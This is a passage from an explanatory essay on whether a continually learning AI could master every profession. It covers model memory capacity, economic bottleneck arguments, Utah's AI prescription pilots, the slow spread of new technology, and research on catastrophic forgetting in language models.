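In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues later found a higher limit of about 3.6 bits per weight, which would raise the total to 450 gigabytes. They trained hundreds of models, including some on random data that could only be memorised. The largest had 1.5 billion weights, so applying their figure to a trillion assumes that the pattern continues. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives the range from such studies as 2 to 4 bits, or 250 to 500 gigabytes for a trillion weights. It also cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a huge public database,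 would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data.

Divided among 1,000 professions, 250 gigabytes is 250 megabytes each. A 400-page book is about 1 megabyte of plain text, so each profession gets room for about 250 books, or more if the text compresses well. Professions also share a lot of their knowledge, which the network has to store only once. Skills can take even less room than facts. The ten-instruction program that OOPS found for the Towers of Hanoi replaces a list of more than a billion moves for 30 disks. On these figures, the general knowledge of every profession might well fit.

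Local detail would not fit in the model's weights. If the learner works for 100 million businesses and needs 1 megabyte of detail about each one, such as who approves payments and which supplier always sends invoices late, it would have to store 100 terabytes. That is 400 times what the weights can hold at 2 bits per weight.

One reply is that the learner could keep these details in files, as agents already do with notes. A 20-terabyte disk holds 80 times as much as a trillion weights. Files may be enough for facts such as a supplier's habits, provided the agent finds the right note when it needs it. They work less well for skills that people can't easily put into words, like the saxophone student's. Sutton would put what the agent learns on the job into the weights, so the limit on how much they can hold would still apply.

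The learner's owner can also save the weights themselves. If each weight takes 1 byte, a copy of a trillion-weight network takes 1 terabyte, so one disk could hold 20 versions, each with skills that the others have lost. If the machine forgot how to audit a bank, an accounting firm could load last year's version, whereas a human accountant would have to study the subject again. For a single client, the firm could store a much smaller file of changes to a shared network. The learner would then be many related specialists, which is closer to Drexler's services than to a single mind that remembers everything.

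## The objection that professions are more than skills

Even if an AI could learn every skill and never lose one, several economists and computer scientists would still expect it to change professional life slowly, or to leave much of it in place. They accept that AI will become very capable, but they think that the slowest part of a job limits the whole job, and that clients and the law require more than skill.

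### The part of a job that stays slow

Let s be the share of a job's time that AI speeds up, and k the number of times faster that part becomes. The whole job then speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/k)

The work that software can't do limits how much it can speed up a whole job. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. Suppose an accountant spends 8 of every 10 hours on work that software can do. If the software is ten times as fast as she is, the 10 hours shrink to 2.8, and the job goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the software is instant, her other 2 hours remain, so the job can go at most five times as fast.

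| Share of time that AI speeds up | Speed-up if that part is 10 times faster | Speed-up if that part is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

On these figures, a learner that adds skills saves more time than one that only gets faster. Making the accountant's software instant raises the speed-up from 3.6 to 5. Teaching the original software enough new tasks to cover 95 percent of her time raises it to 6.9.

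Here too, the number of accountants who keep their jobs depends on demand. If accountants work five times as fast and lower prices double the demand for their work, firms need two-fifths as many accountants.

### Weak links in an economy

The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. They call a task a weak link if plenty of other work can't make up for a shortage of it. Computers show how little abundance in one area can do. According to *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of an article by Charles Jones, a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet American income per person still grows at about 2 percent a year, as it has since 1870.

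In the model, the strength of weak links depends on a number, σ (sigma), that measures how easily one kind of work can substitute for another. If σ is zero, nothing can substitute for anything else. If it is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of one kind of work is enough for unlimited output. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3. If machines start doing a share s of the economy's work in unlimited amounts, then

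new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of American GDP, so unlimited software would raise output by less than 1 percent. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer, at about a third of GDP. Unlimited cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth. If σ were 0.75, output would more than triple, so the result depends heavily on σ. The calculation also assumes that the amount of other work stays the same, and output would rise further if displaced office workers moved into that work.

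Professions can change hugely even if GDP rises only a little. In the calculation for cognitive work, GDP rises by less than a fifth even though machines do everything that accountants and lawyers now do at a computer. Weak links therefore give little reason to expect accountants to keep their jobs, though they are a good reason to doubt forecasts of explosive growth.

The long-run result depends on whether any tasks stay with people for good. If 5 percent do, the formula gives output of about 3.6 times its present level, after which growth slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably still do some kinds of work for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes, which happens around 2060 in a simulation where the whole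 economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but their machines had kept improving at the old ones, the businesses would have lost 87 percent of their productivity growth up to 2023. The figure is rough because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over. But it is consistent with the arithmetic for a single job, where covering more tasks matters more than doing the same ones faster.

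Critics mostly object to the timing. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about a talk by Jones, predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario, because its author expects automation to come sooner than Jones does. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the wider disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each side takes weak links.

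### O-rings inside a job

In 1986, the space shuttle Challenger exploded because rubber seals called O-rings had become brittle in the cold. The economist Michael Kremer later used the seals' name for production in which one bad step can ruin the whole product. If a job has ten steps and a worker gets each one right 95 percent of the time, all ten are right only about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰).

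Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation* (2026), apply this to jobs that machines partly take over. Suppose a machine does nine of the ten steps perfectly and the worker keeps the tenth. The result is now sound 95 percent of the time. If she takes more care and gets her step right 99 percent of the time, the success rate rises by 4 percentage points. Before the machine arrived, the same improvement would have added only 2.5 points, because errors in other steps would have spoiled some of her good work. The economist David Autor made the general point in 2015, writing that tasks machines can't take over "are generally complemented" by automation (quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work*, 2022).

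The worker also has more time for the step she keeps. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. In *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026), Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and so can put more care into strategy. He uses it to interpret a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that if AI does 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 percent.

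This mechanism can also hurt the worker. If a machine could do the last step with 99 percent reliability, the same 4-percentage-point improvement that made her extra care valuable would be the firm's gain from replacing her. Gans accepts that the effect on wages is hard to predict once full automation becomes credible.

The effect on wages and employment also depends on which tasks the machine takes over, according to work by Autor and Neil Thompson that Gans summarises. If software removes the routine part of an accounting clerk's job, the remaining work is harder, fewer people qualify for it, and wages can rise while employment falls. If a machine takes over the expert part, more people can do the rest, so employment may rise while wages fall. A forecast that only counts the tasks AI can do will miss both effects.

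Firms may even give AI a step that people do better. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model work as a sequence of steps in which AI can do several in a row. Suppose AI drafts a report, the figures are checked, and AI then formats it. A person does the check for $2 and the AI for $3, but passing the report to the person and back adds $2, bringing the person's total to $4. The firm therefore leaves the whole chain to the AI. Consistent with this model, Demirer and colleagues found in existing data that AI is more likely to do a step if it also does the neighbouring ones.

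### What a perfect learner could not take over

Bottlenecks limit the AI only while people still do some of the work. If the AI learns enough to reduce their share from 20 percent to 1 percent, the maximum speed-up rises from 5 times to 100 times. The objection holds permanently only if some part of the work can't be learned or can't be handed over.

Physical work is an obvious candidate for the part of a profession that goes beyond skills, because a network can't rewire a house without a body. But Patel and Bengio both expect robots to overcome this limit eventually. Until then, people may still do the physical work without being members of the profession. For example, an auditor visits a warehouse because someone has to judge whether the stock is there. If an AI can judge this from live video, a warehouse worker can walk the aisles with a phone, and the audit firm needs no auditor on site.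 A midwife would be harder to replace this way, because part of her expertise is manual.

Professions may also depend on tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise a face, for example, without being able to explain how. In 2014, Autor used this idea, which he called Polanyi's paradox, to explain why computers had not taken over more jobs. Programmers had to state every rule that a computer followed, so people kept the tasks whose rules nobody could state, such as identifying a bird from a glimpse or writing a persuasive paragraph.

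The General Problem Solver had this limitation, but neural networks don't, because they learn from examples. Language models now write persuasive paragraphs although nobody gave them the rules. Autor discussed machine learning as a possible way around the paradox, though he found its results at the time patchy. Tacit knowledge is still a problem where nobody has recorded any examples, as with the way one laboratory prepares its slides. That is a serious objection to training every skill in advance, but a much weaker one to a system that learns on the job, because such a system could collect the examples itself, as an apprentice does, if it had the right sensors and people allowed it to be there.

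Clients may also want a human for reasons other than skill. A patient who prefers a human doctor because she thinks doctors make fewer mistakes may change her mind if AI becomes more reliable, but a mourner who wants a human priest probably won't. In *What remains scarce after AGI*, the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell discuss a "relational sector" of such work, including parts of medicine, art and personal services.

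An AI cannot remove that kind of preference by learning more, but the preference applies to only part of the work in most professions. A client may want a person to tell her that she owes a large tax bill, but not care who worked it out. The person who tells her may not need an accountant's training. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) notes that every standard model of advanced automation shares Restrepo's conclusion that labour's share of income falls towards zero. To prevent that, people would have to keep spending a substantial share of their growing incomes on human work.

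Finally, someone has to decide what the work is for. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices (a common calculation on tables of numbers) quickly, but people must still decide "what matrix to invert" and what hypothesis to test. Part of this is a skill, as when an architect learns to find out what clients want when they can't describe it. Models could learn that too, although Fable 5 was still worse than researchers at choosing between research proposals. A machine can't have wants on the client's behalf, but those wants belong to the client, not the architect. If the client can tell an AI directly what she wants, her right to decide doesn't give the architect any work.

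### Licences and liability in Utah

The law can reserve a task for people no matter how well a machine does it. For example, states normally allow only licensed clinicians to prescribe drugs, though Utah is testing a looser rule.

In 2024, Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office and the agency that regulates a field can together set aside state rules for one company's AI for up to 12 months, with at most two extensions. The office's first medical pilot lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the licensing division agrees not to penalise the company for letting its AI authorise renewals, and not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber. Patients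 who are harmed can still sue.

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot at once. The state refused the next day, replying that a physician was still checking every renewal and that the board's role was advisory (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). So the profession's own board could not stop the pilot, although it now has a working group that reviews new proposals.

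In autumn 2026 the state went further and let an AI from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the pilot has three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out.
2. In a stage covering 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself, and a physician reviews them afterwards every day.
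3. After that, a physician reviews a sample every week.

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives different terms for such pilots. At first, two physicians approve each prescription. Reviews become weekly once the AI and the physicians agree at least 95 percent of the time, and the last stage has monthly audits of at least 10 percent of cases. On either account, the scope is narrow. The AI can only choose creams and other topical treatments from an approved list, and it can't treat minors, pregnant patients or severe acne.

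Each prescription still goes out under a named physician's licence, and the company must insure itself against malpractice claims or pay them from its own funds. A person therefore remains legally responsible, but this may not take much of their time. Suppose an ordinary acne consultation takes 15 minutes and reviewing an AI's prescription takes 2. For 1,000 patients, consultations would take 250 hours, reviewing every prescription about 33, and reviewing a tenth of them just over 3. By reviewing only a tenth, one physician could be responsible for the work of 75, if she was willing to answer for prescriptions she had never seen and an insurer was willing to cover them.

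Governments can therefore change the licensing rules that stand in AI's way. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, said his department "draws and redraws those lines all the time" in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*. But a state can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot raises the question of whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review.

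The Utah model would also work badly for a continual learner. Each agreement covers one company, one product and one defined set of tasks, so a system that could practise all of medicine would still need approval for each small area separately. If it updated its weights every night, the physicians who checked its first 100 prescriptions would have tested a version that was no longer in use. Regulators could require it to stop learning during the pilot, but then it would lose the ability that was supposed to set it apart.

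### Why the spread could take decades

People may keep doing a task long after machines could do it. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed the economy over decades. They distinguish three processes that people often confuse. Invention produces new methods, such as a better language model. Innovation turns those methods into useful products. Diffusion happens as people and organisations adopt the products and change how they work. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, uses law as an example. Building the model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool widely is diffusion.

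In a presentation for the World Bank, Narayanan divides diffusion further into early adoption and adaptation. He also argues that testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful. A model might answer every question on an accounting exam correctly and still not help a firm that keeps its records in software the model can't open.

AT&T is an extreme case of slow diffusion. Telephone operators, who connected calls by hand, once made up more than half of its workforce. Inventors developed mechanical switching in the 1880s, but AT&T didn't start replacing operators with it until the late 1910s. Feigenbaum and Gross (2022) found in *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation* that the firm took nearly a century to automate this one function. Operators worked with almost every other part of the business, so replacing them meant changing those parts too.

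Narayanan and Kapoor don't base their view on AI progress being slow. When GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, some became more sympathetic to the essay. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, called this a strange reaction, since a single product release is weak evidence about where AI is heading. Likewise, AI's solution of a Millennium Prize problem in 2026 doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because it is evidence about ability and not about how quickly organisations change.

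In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) treated whether AI is normal as a fundamental question. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) presents newer evidence for some points the blogger Scott Alexander made in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Its author thinks the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but that has no bearing on whether it is true.

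A better objection is that earlier technologies couldn't help with their own adoption. An electric motor, for example, couldn't redesign the factory around it. A general learner could study a firm's old software, write the missing connections and learn how each department works, much as Patel expects of an AI employee. This would shorten the delays from adapting products to workplaces, but it would do much less about delays from regulators, existing contracts or clients who refuse consent. Nolla's pilot, for instance, runs for a year regardless of how fast its software learns.

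Narayanan and Kapoor would expect slow adoption even of models that could do the work, so slow adoption alone can't show that Patel is right to blame the models. Slow adoption would be better evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor in a profession where AI had already proved able to do the whole job in ordinary working conditions.

### Comparative advantage

Some economists argue that people would still have work even if AI could do everything better, because computing power is limited. An hour of computing used for one task isn't available for another, so it makes sense to leave people the tasks where AI's advantage over them is smallest. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain why countries trade.

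Suppose an AI can produce either 100 tax returns or 20 client letters in an hour of computing, and an accountant can produce either 2 returns or 1 letter in an hour. The AI is faster at both, but each letter it writes uses computing that could have produced 5 returns, while the accountant gives up only 2 returns to write one. If she writes the letter instead, the firm gets 5 more returns from the AI and 2 fewer from her, so she keeps a job writing letters.

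But her pay is limited by the price of computing. Each hour she works saves the firm 3 minutes of computing, so the firm won't pay her more than those 3 minutes are worth. If an hour of computing costs $400, she can earn up to $20 an hour, but if the price falls to $40, she can earn at most $2. The $50 wage of Restrepo's accountant rests on the same principle, which protects wages only while computing is scarce enough to be expensive relative to what people need to live on. Fortune (2026) judged that the present looks more like a transition in which AI gains new abilities in sudden leaps than one held back by scarce computing. Restrepo expects a profession's wages to fall suddenly when AI advances in such leaps.

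Employing someone also has costs that the simple version of the argument leaves out, because the firm has to supervise her, insure her and pass work to and from her. If those costs exceed the value of the computing she saves, the firm is better off without her even if she works for nothing.

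## Learning new skills without losing old ones

The arguments about bottlenecks and wages rest on the assumption that a capable learner exists. The claim about professions first requires building one, which depends on whether a network's weights can take in one skill after another.

### Forgetting with a single weight

Suppose a network has one weight, w, and its output is simply the value of w. Task A needs the output to be 1, and task B needs it to be −1. The error on each task is the squared distance from the right answer:

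error on A = (w − 1)²

error on B = (w + 1)²

Training on A moves w to 1, where the error on A is zero. Training on B alone then moves w to −1, which raises the error on A to 4. Nothing prevents this increase because training on B doesn't measure the error on A.

One remedy is a penalty for leaving the value that A needs. Training then looks for the w that minimises

(w + 1)² + λ(w − 1)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The lowest total is at w = (λ − 1) ÷ (λ + 1).

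| λ | w | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 |

A stronger penalty protects A at the expense of B, and no value of λ gets both right.

A second weight removes the conflict if the network has an input that identifies the task. Let t be an input that is 0 during task A and 1 during task B, and let the output be w + v × t. With w = 1 and v = −2, the output is 1 for A and −1 for B, so both errors are zero. Ordinary training on B alone instead changes both weights equally, from w = 1 and v = 0 to w = 0 and v = −1, which leaves an error of 1 on A. To reach zero error on both tasks, training has to hold w fixed or keep including examples from A.

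Large networks more often have trouble finding weights that work for both old and new tasks than having room for them. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) notes that the amount of forgetting also depends on how the tasks are related. If both tasks push the shared weights the same way, learning the second does little harm to the first. Extra weights don't help if the input doesn't show which task applies. For example, however large a system is, it can't determine which year's tax rate to use for an invoice with no date.

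### What each remedy costs

Replay mixes examples of old tasks into the new training. With two weights, it finds the perfect solution because the training program now measures both errors. The training it requires grows with the number of old skills, as in Schmidhuber's design. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) also points out that language models already go through several rounds of training with different aims, which makes it hard to decide what to replay. Someone also has to keep the old examples, which a client may not allow. LAMOL avoids this by having the model write imitations of its old examples, but this takes extra computing, and a model that has begun to forget a task may imitate its examples badly.

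Weight protection works like the penalty in the table. The best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, estimates how much each weight matters for old tasks and penalises changes to the important ones. It needs no old examples, but the estimates require computation, and the protected weights are less available for new tasks.

A third approach freezes the network and trains a small new part for each task. The most popular version, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), learns a compact set of adjustments to the existing weights. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained with LoRA forgot less than models trained the ordinary way but also learned less, because a small part has limited capacity. If every skill has its own part, the system must also choose the right part for each job, and later skills can't easily improve earlier ones.

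Developers often merge the new part into the main weights instead, and then forgetting returns. Some researchers try to prevent this by making successive updates change the network in unrelated directions. *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes several such methods and proposes a different one that changes only the weights it traces to the ability in question. The proposed method belongs to the fourth family, which keeps the network the same size and updates only a few weights at a time.

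### When a network can no longer learn

A network can also lose its ability to learn. In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues reported in *Nature* that standard networks trained on very long series of tasks gradually got worse at learning new ones, until they did no better than shallow networks. Part of the problem is that some units end up giving the same output for every input. If a unit always outputs zero, the training program gets no information about how to improve it. The researchers' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to new random values. Networks trained this way kept learning.

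Sutton and Javed now think related ideas can deal with forgetting too. According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. But the 2024 work was mainly about staying able to learn, which is a different problem from keeping old skills. Resetting a rarely used unit frees it for new learning, but if that unit helped with an unusual kind of lease, the reset erases some of that skill.

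Sutton's OaK design, which he presented in 2025, bears more directly on forgetting. According to Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the system learns a separate step size for each weight, which sets how far training moves that weight at a time. In the example with two weights, a step size of zero for w and a normal one for v would lead to the perfect solution without any more practice on A. It is much harder to work out which weights to hold still when there are a trillion of them. Sutton treated continual learning in deep networks as a missing piece that parts of OaK needed.

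He and Javed left the AI company Keen Technologies in 2026 to found Oak Lab in Toronto. In The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton calls current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and says they need fundamentally new ideas. The claim that forgetting can be cured will remain a prediction until the lab publishes a network that learns a long series of skills and keeps them.

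### Storing facts in a few weights

Lin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested the fourth family on a language model with 1.3 billion weights. They replaced part of one layer with a memory of a million slots. The model uses only a tiny fraction of these slots for each word. To store a new fact, the training program changes just the 500 slots that the model uses heavily for that fact but rarely for general text. Slots that help with grammar are used in all kinds of text, so the program leaves them unchanged.

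Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, then tested it on a different set of general-knowledge questions. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains all the weights further, cut its score by 89 percent. LoRA cut it by 71 percent, and the sparse method by only 11 percent, although the sparse method learned the new facts at least as well. Its success depended on which slots it changed, because changing every slot that the facts used still caused heavy forgetting.

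A follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), added memory layers to already trained models. This makes the method more practical, because developers don't have to build a new model around the memory. It again found little forgetting, while full fine-tuning badly damaged the models' mathematical reasoning. But both tests mostly involved facts, whereas reading an X-ray depends on abilities that many tasks share. Updating a few hundred rarely used slots may not be enough to improve those abilities.

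### Models that write their own lessons

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model reads a passage, writes a list of the passage's implications, and trains on the list, much as students often rewrite their lecture notes before an exam. Reinforcement learning rewards the lists that most improve the model's later answers, so the model gets better at writing material it can learn from.

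They used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, and asked it questions about passages it could no longer see.

| Training material | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage itself | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's own list, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% |
| The passage and a list by the larger model GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| SEAL, after reinforcement learning | 47.0% |

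Training on the text alone taught the model almost nothing, so the form of the material matters as much as the method of updating weights. But when Zweiger and colleagues gave SEAL eight passages in a row, updating it after each, its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse, though the model didn't collapse. They had not included any protection against forgetting. SEAL is also slow to train, since testing each candidate list takes 30 to 45 seconds.

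Google researchers added such a protection in *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026). Their system alternates normal use with a "sleep" phase, in which the network takes in little or no new information. During this phase, it first switches on unused weights and transfers recent learning to them, then trains on examples it has generated. In their version of SEAL's test, the system answered 48.9 percent of the questions, compared with 46.7 percent for SEAL and 35.7 percent for their system without the self-generated examples. The gain over SEAL is small, and the network has to keep growing to make room for what it learns.

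### Twenty facts in a row

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues at Baseten (2026) studied how a series of updates causes forgetting. They invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C, and taught 20 of them, one at a time, to a model with 4 billion weights. They tested whether the model could use a fact as well as repeat it, for example by asking whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen.

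When each fact was taught by repeating a single statement about it, the final model correctly answered only 1 percent of the questions about the first 19 facts. With 24 varied examples of each fact, including questions and consequences, the final model correctly answered 46 percent.

O'Neill and colleagues found an unexpected reason in a separate experiment. They taught the model one fact and then ten more, varying the teaching method for the first fact independently of the method for the other ten.

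| How they taught the first fact | Score on it after ten repetitive lessons | Score on it after ten varied lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Whether the network kept the first fact depended on how it was taught the later ones. How it was taught the first fact made no clear difference. Narrow, repetitive training seems to damage whatever the network already holds. This could be a serious problem for on-the-job learning. A bookkeeper's day is repetitive, so training directly on records of it might have the same effect. A system like SEAL, which turns experience into varied lessons, might avoid this damage.

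They also tested one of the methods for making successive updates change the network in unrelated directions. It reduced the overlap between updates by more than half. Accuracy on the harder questions was 46.7 percent with the method and 44.4 percent without it, but this difference is too small to show that the method helped.

Forgetting was often incomplete. In 54 cases, the model trained by repetition failed every question about an earlier fact but typically kept 69 percent of the boost that training had given to the fact's statement. The weights still held a trace of the fact, but the model couldn't use it. The claim about professions allows for some relearning, so it would be useful to know how much practice it takes to make such a fact usable again.

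### Learning skills from its own answers

A fact about Zorvathine is much smaller than a professional skill. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, tested skills, using a method in which one model plays both teacher and student:

1. Give the teacher a question together with an expert's worked answer.
2. Give the student only the question, and have it write its own answer.
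3. Compare, word by word, how the teacher and the student would have continued that answer.
4. Adjust the student's weights towards the teacher's choices.

This method is the on-policy distillation that developers use to merge specialists, except that the specialist is the same model with an example in its prompt. On a test of using software tools, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42 percent of problems alone and 100 percent with a suitable example, so the model with the example could act as a teacher for the model without it. Its outputs with the example also stayed fairly close to its normal ones, which means that training towards them changes the network less than training it to copy an expert's exact words.

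Shenfeld and colleagues trained the model on three skills in a row: answering science questions, using tools and reasoning about medical cases. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model got worse at each skill once training on the next one began, but it learned each new skill and largely kept the earlier ones when trained with self-distillation.

In another test, the model learned about natural disasters from 2025, which its original training didn't cover. It then answered 89 percent of direct questions fully correctly, compared with 80 percent after ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers. On indirect questions, such as which countries had needed international aid, the scores were 98 and 80 percent.

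The method took about 2.5 times as much computing as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. It did worse than fine-tuning in a model with 3 billion weights, which learned too little from examples to be a useful teacher. On the science questions, its lead grew from four points at 7 billion weights to seven at 14 billion, so larger models may benefit more. The method also can't teach a model something the model fails to understand from an example. Models trained with it still lost some of their old ability.

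On-policy distillation did worse than ordinary training on varied examples in O'Neill and colleagues' test with 20 facts. With two versions of it, the model answered 27 and 31 percent of questions about earlier facts, compared with 46 percent for ordinary training. The teacher in these versions saw the fact itself instead of a worked answer, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier one. Together, the two results suggest that no single method is best for everything a worker has to learn.

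### Fast and slow weights

Another Google project, *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), protects against forgetting by building the network from several blocks that learn at different speeds. Suppose one block updates after every thousand words, the next after every hundred thousand and the last after every ten million. After ten million words, the first block has changed 10,000 times and the last only once. The fast block learns the current task while the slow one preserves long-standing knowledge.

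The Hope architecture can start from an existing model. The researchers converted Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights, trained them further on 15 billion tokens, and taught them to sort short texts into 70 to 150 categories introduced over time. Hope did better than elastic weight consolidation and the other methods tested. In a second test, the models learned Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other, and then translated both into English. The ordinary model lost most of what it had learned when it had to learn both languages. Hope with three extra memory levels did almost as well as when it learned each language separately.

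This is encouraging, because translating is closer to a professional skill than recalling a fact, but two languages are a short sequence to test. The 2026 sleep paper also notes that forgetting can still happen when all the blocks update at the same time, which is partly why the sleep phase was added.

### Facts that change

Keeping knowledge is a mistake once it is out of date. If the tax rate rises from 20 to 25 percent, the penalty in the one-weight example does harm by pulling the system back towards the old rate. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026), a study led from Berkeley, therefore tests separately whether a model can learn in new fields and whether it can replace facts that have changed.

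It compares eight methods on Qwen3-8B. In the first test, the model learned to use tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions, with 500 examples of each. Only self-distillation left the model at or above its starting level in all three, which supports Shenfeld and colleagues' result.

The second test used Wikipedia facts that changed between November 2025 and February 2026, in three rounds of 500. Self-distillation failed to learn the changes, but the test doesn't show that it corrupts existing knowledge. Its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 in the original version of the test, where many of the apparent changes were only reformatting. In a cleaned version, that drop disappeared, though the method still failed to learn the new facts. Even the best methods learned little. Two that score the model's own attempts reached about 0.22 on the last round,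 compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. Each round consisted of only about 16 training steps, so longer training might have helped.

A third test resembles professional judgment more closely. The model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each share price would rise over the following 30 days. Standard reinforcement learning had done well on the changed facts, but here it made the model worse, apparently because share prices depend so much on luck that the training rewarded wrong reasoning. An accountant who estimates unpaid bills gets the same kind of late and partly random feedback. Self-distillation raised accuracy from roughly 50 percent to about 62 percent on years the model had not yet studied, but each year had only 50 test reports, so the gain could be due to chance.

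### From three skills to a working life

Forgetting remains a problem in more recent results. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), from August, presents a method that lets a model learn without altering its released file. After the first of four batches of 500 facts, the model recalled 50.9 percent of that batch. Its recall of the same batch fell to 33.5 percent after the second, 19.9 percent after the third and 15.7 percent after the fourth. Each update also used some of the limited room for later ones. In November, *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) still described forgetting as a persistent challenge.

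| Method | Learned in a row | Effect on earlier learning |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse memory | 1,000 facts | General-knowledge score fell by 11 percent |
| SEAL | 8 passages | Gradual decline |
| Hope | 2 languages | Nearly all kept |
| Self-distillation | 3 skills | Largely kept |
| Varied examples | 20 facts | 46 percent of questions about earlier facts answered |
| In-cell learning | 4 batches of 500 facts | First batch fell from 50.9 to 15.7 percent |

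An accountant who learned one lasting lesson every working day for 40 years would learn about 10,000 lessons. Suppose a network learned each lesson in a separate update, and each update erased the same fraction of everything it had learned before. To keep half of its first lesson after 10,000 updates, the network could lose at most 0.007 percent per update. If the developer batched the lessons into monthly updates, there would be only 480 updates, and the network could lose up to 0.14 percent in each. In-cell learning lost about a third of its first batch in a single update. Sparse memory would keep 31 percent of its original score after 10,000 facts (0.89¹⁰) if it kept losing old knowledge at the rate Lin and colleagues measured, which was 11 percent per 1,000 facts.

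This calculation is too pessimistic about skills in regular use. A system that records invoices every day practises that skill constantly, so the skills most at risk are the rarely used ones, such as winding up a bankrupt company. The models in these series were also small, with at most about 8 billion weights, and larger ones may forget less. On the other hand, results from three skills are weak evidence of what happens after 300.

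Another limitation is that most of the experiments measured whether old skills survived, but not whether they made the next skill quicker to learn, which is much of the purpose of continual learning.

### Do public models learn from their users?

As of December 2026, no leading public model is documented as updating its own weights from use. Researchers at Meta, Google and MIT describe language models as static, or largely static, after release, and say this is why they are working on the problem.

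Some companies come close to continual learning by training on their users' interactions and frequently releasing new versions. *Former Google and Apple Researchers Launch a Startup* describes Trajectory, a company that wants to offer this to other businesses. Its founder, Malde, thinks a few companies are already getting close.

The venture capital firm Radical Ventures says that Writer, a company it invests in, already sells "self-evolving" models that periodically store recent insights in their weights. That would be a commercial example of learning from use, though the claim comes from an investor and doesn't concern one of the leading models. To judge how much it matters, a buyer would need to know how many updates a model can take before its older skills get worse.

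## Whether AI agents get better with experience

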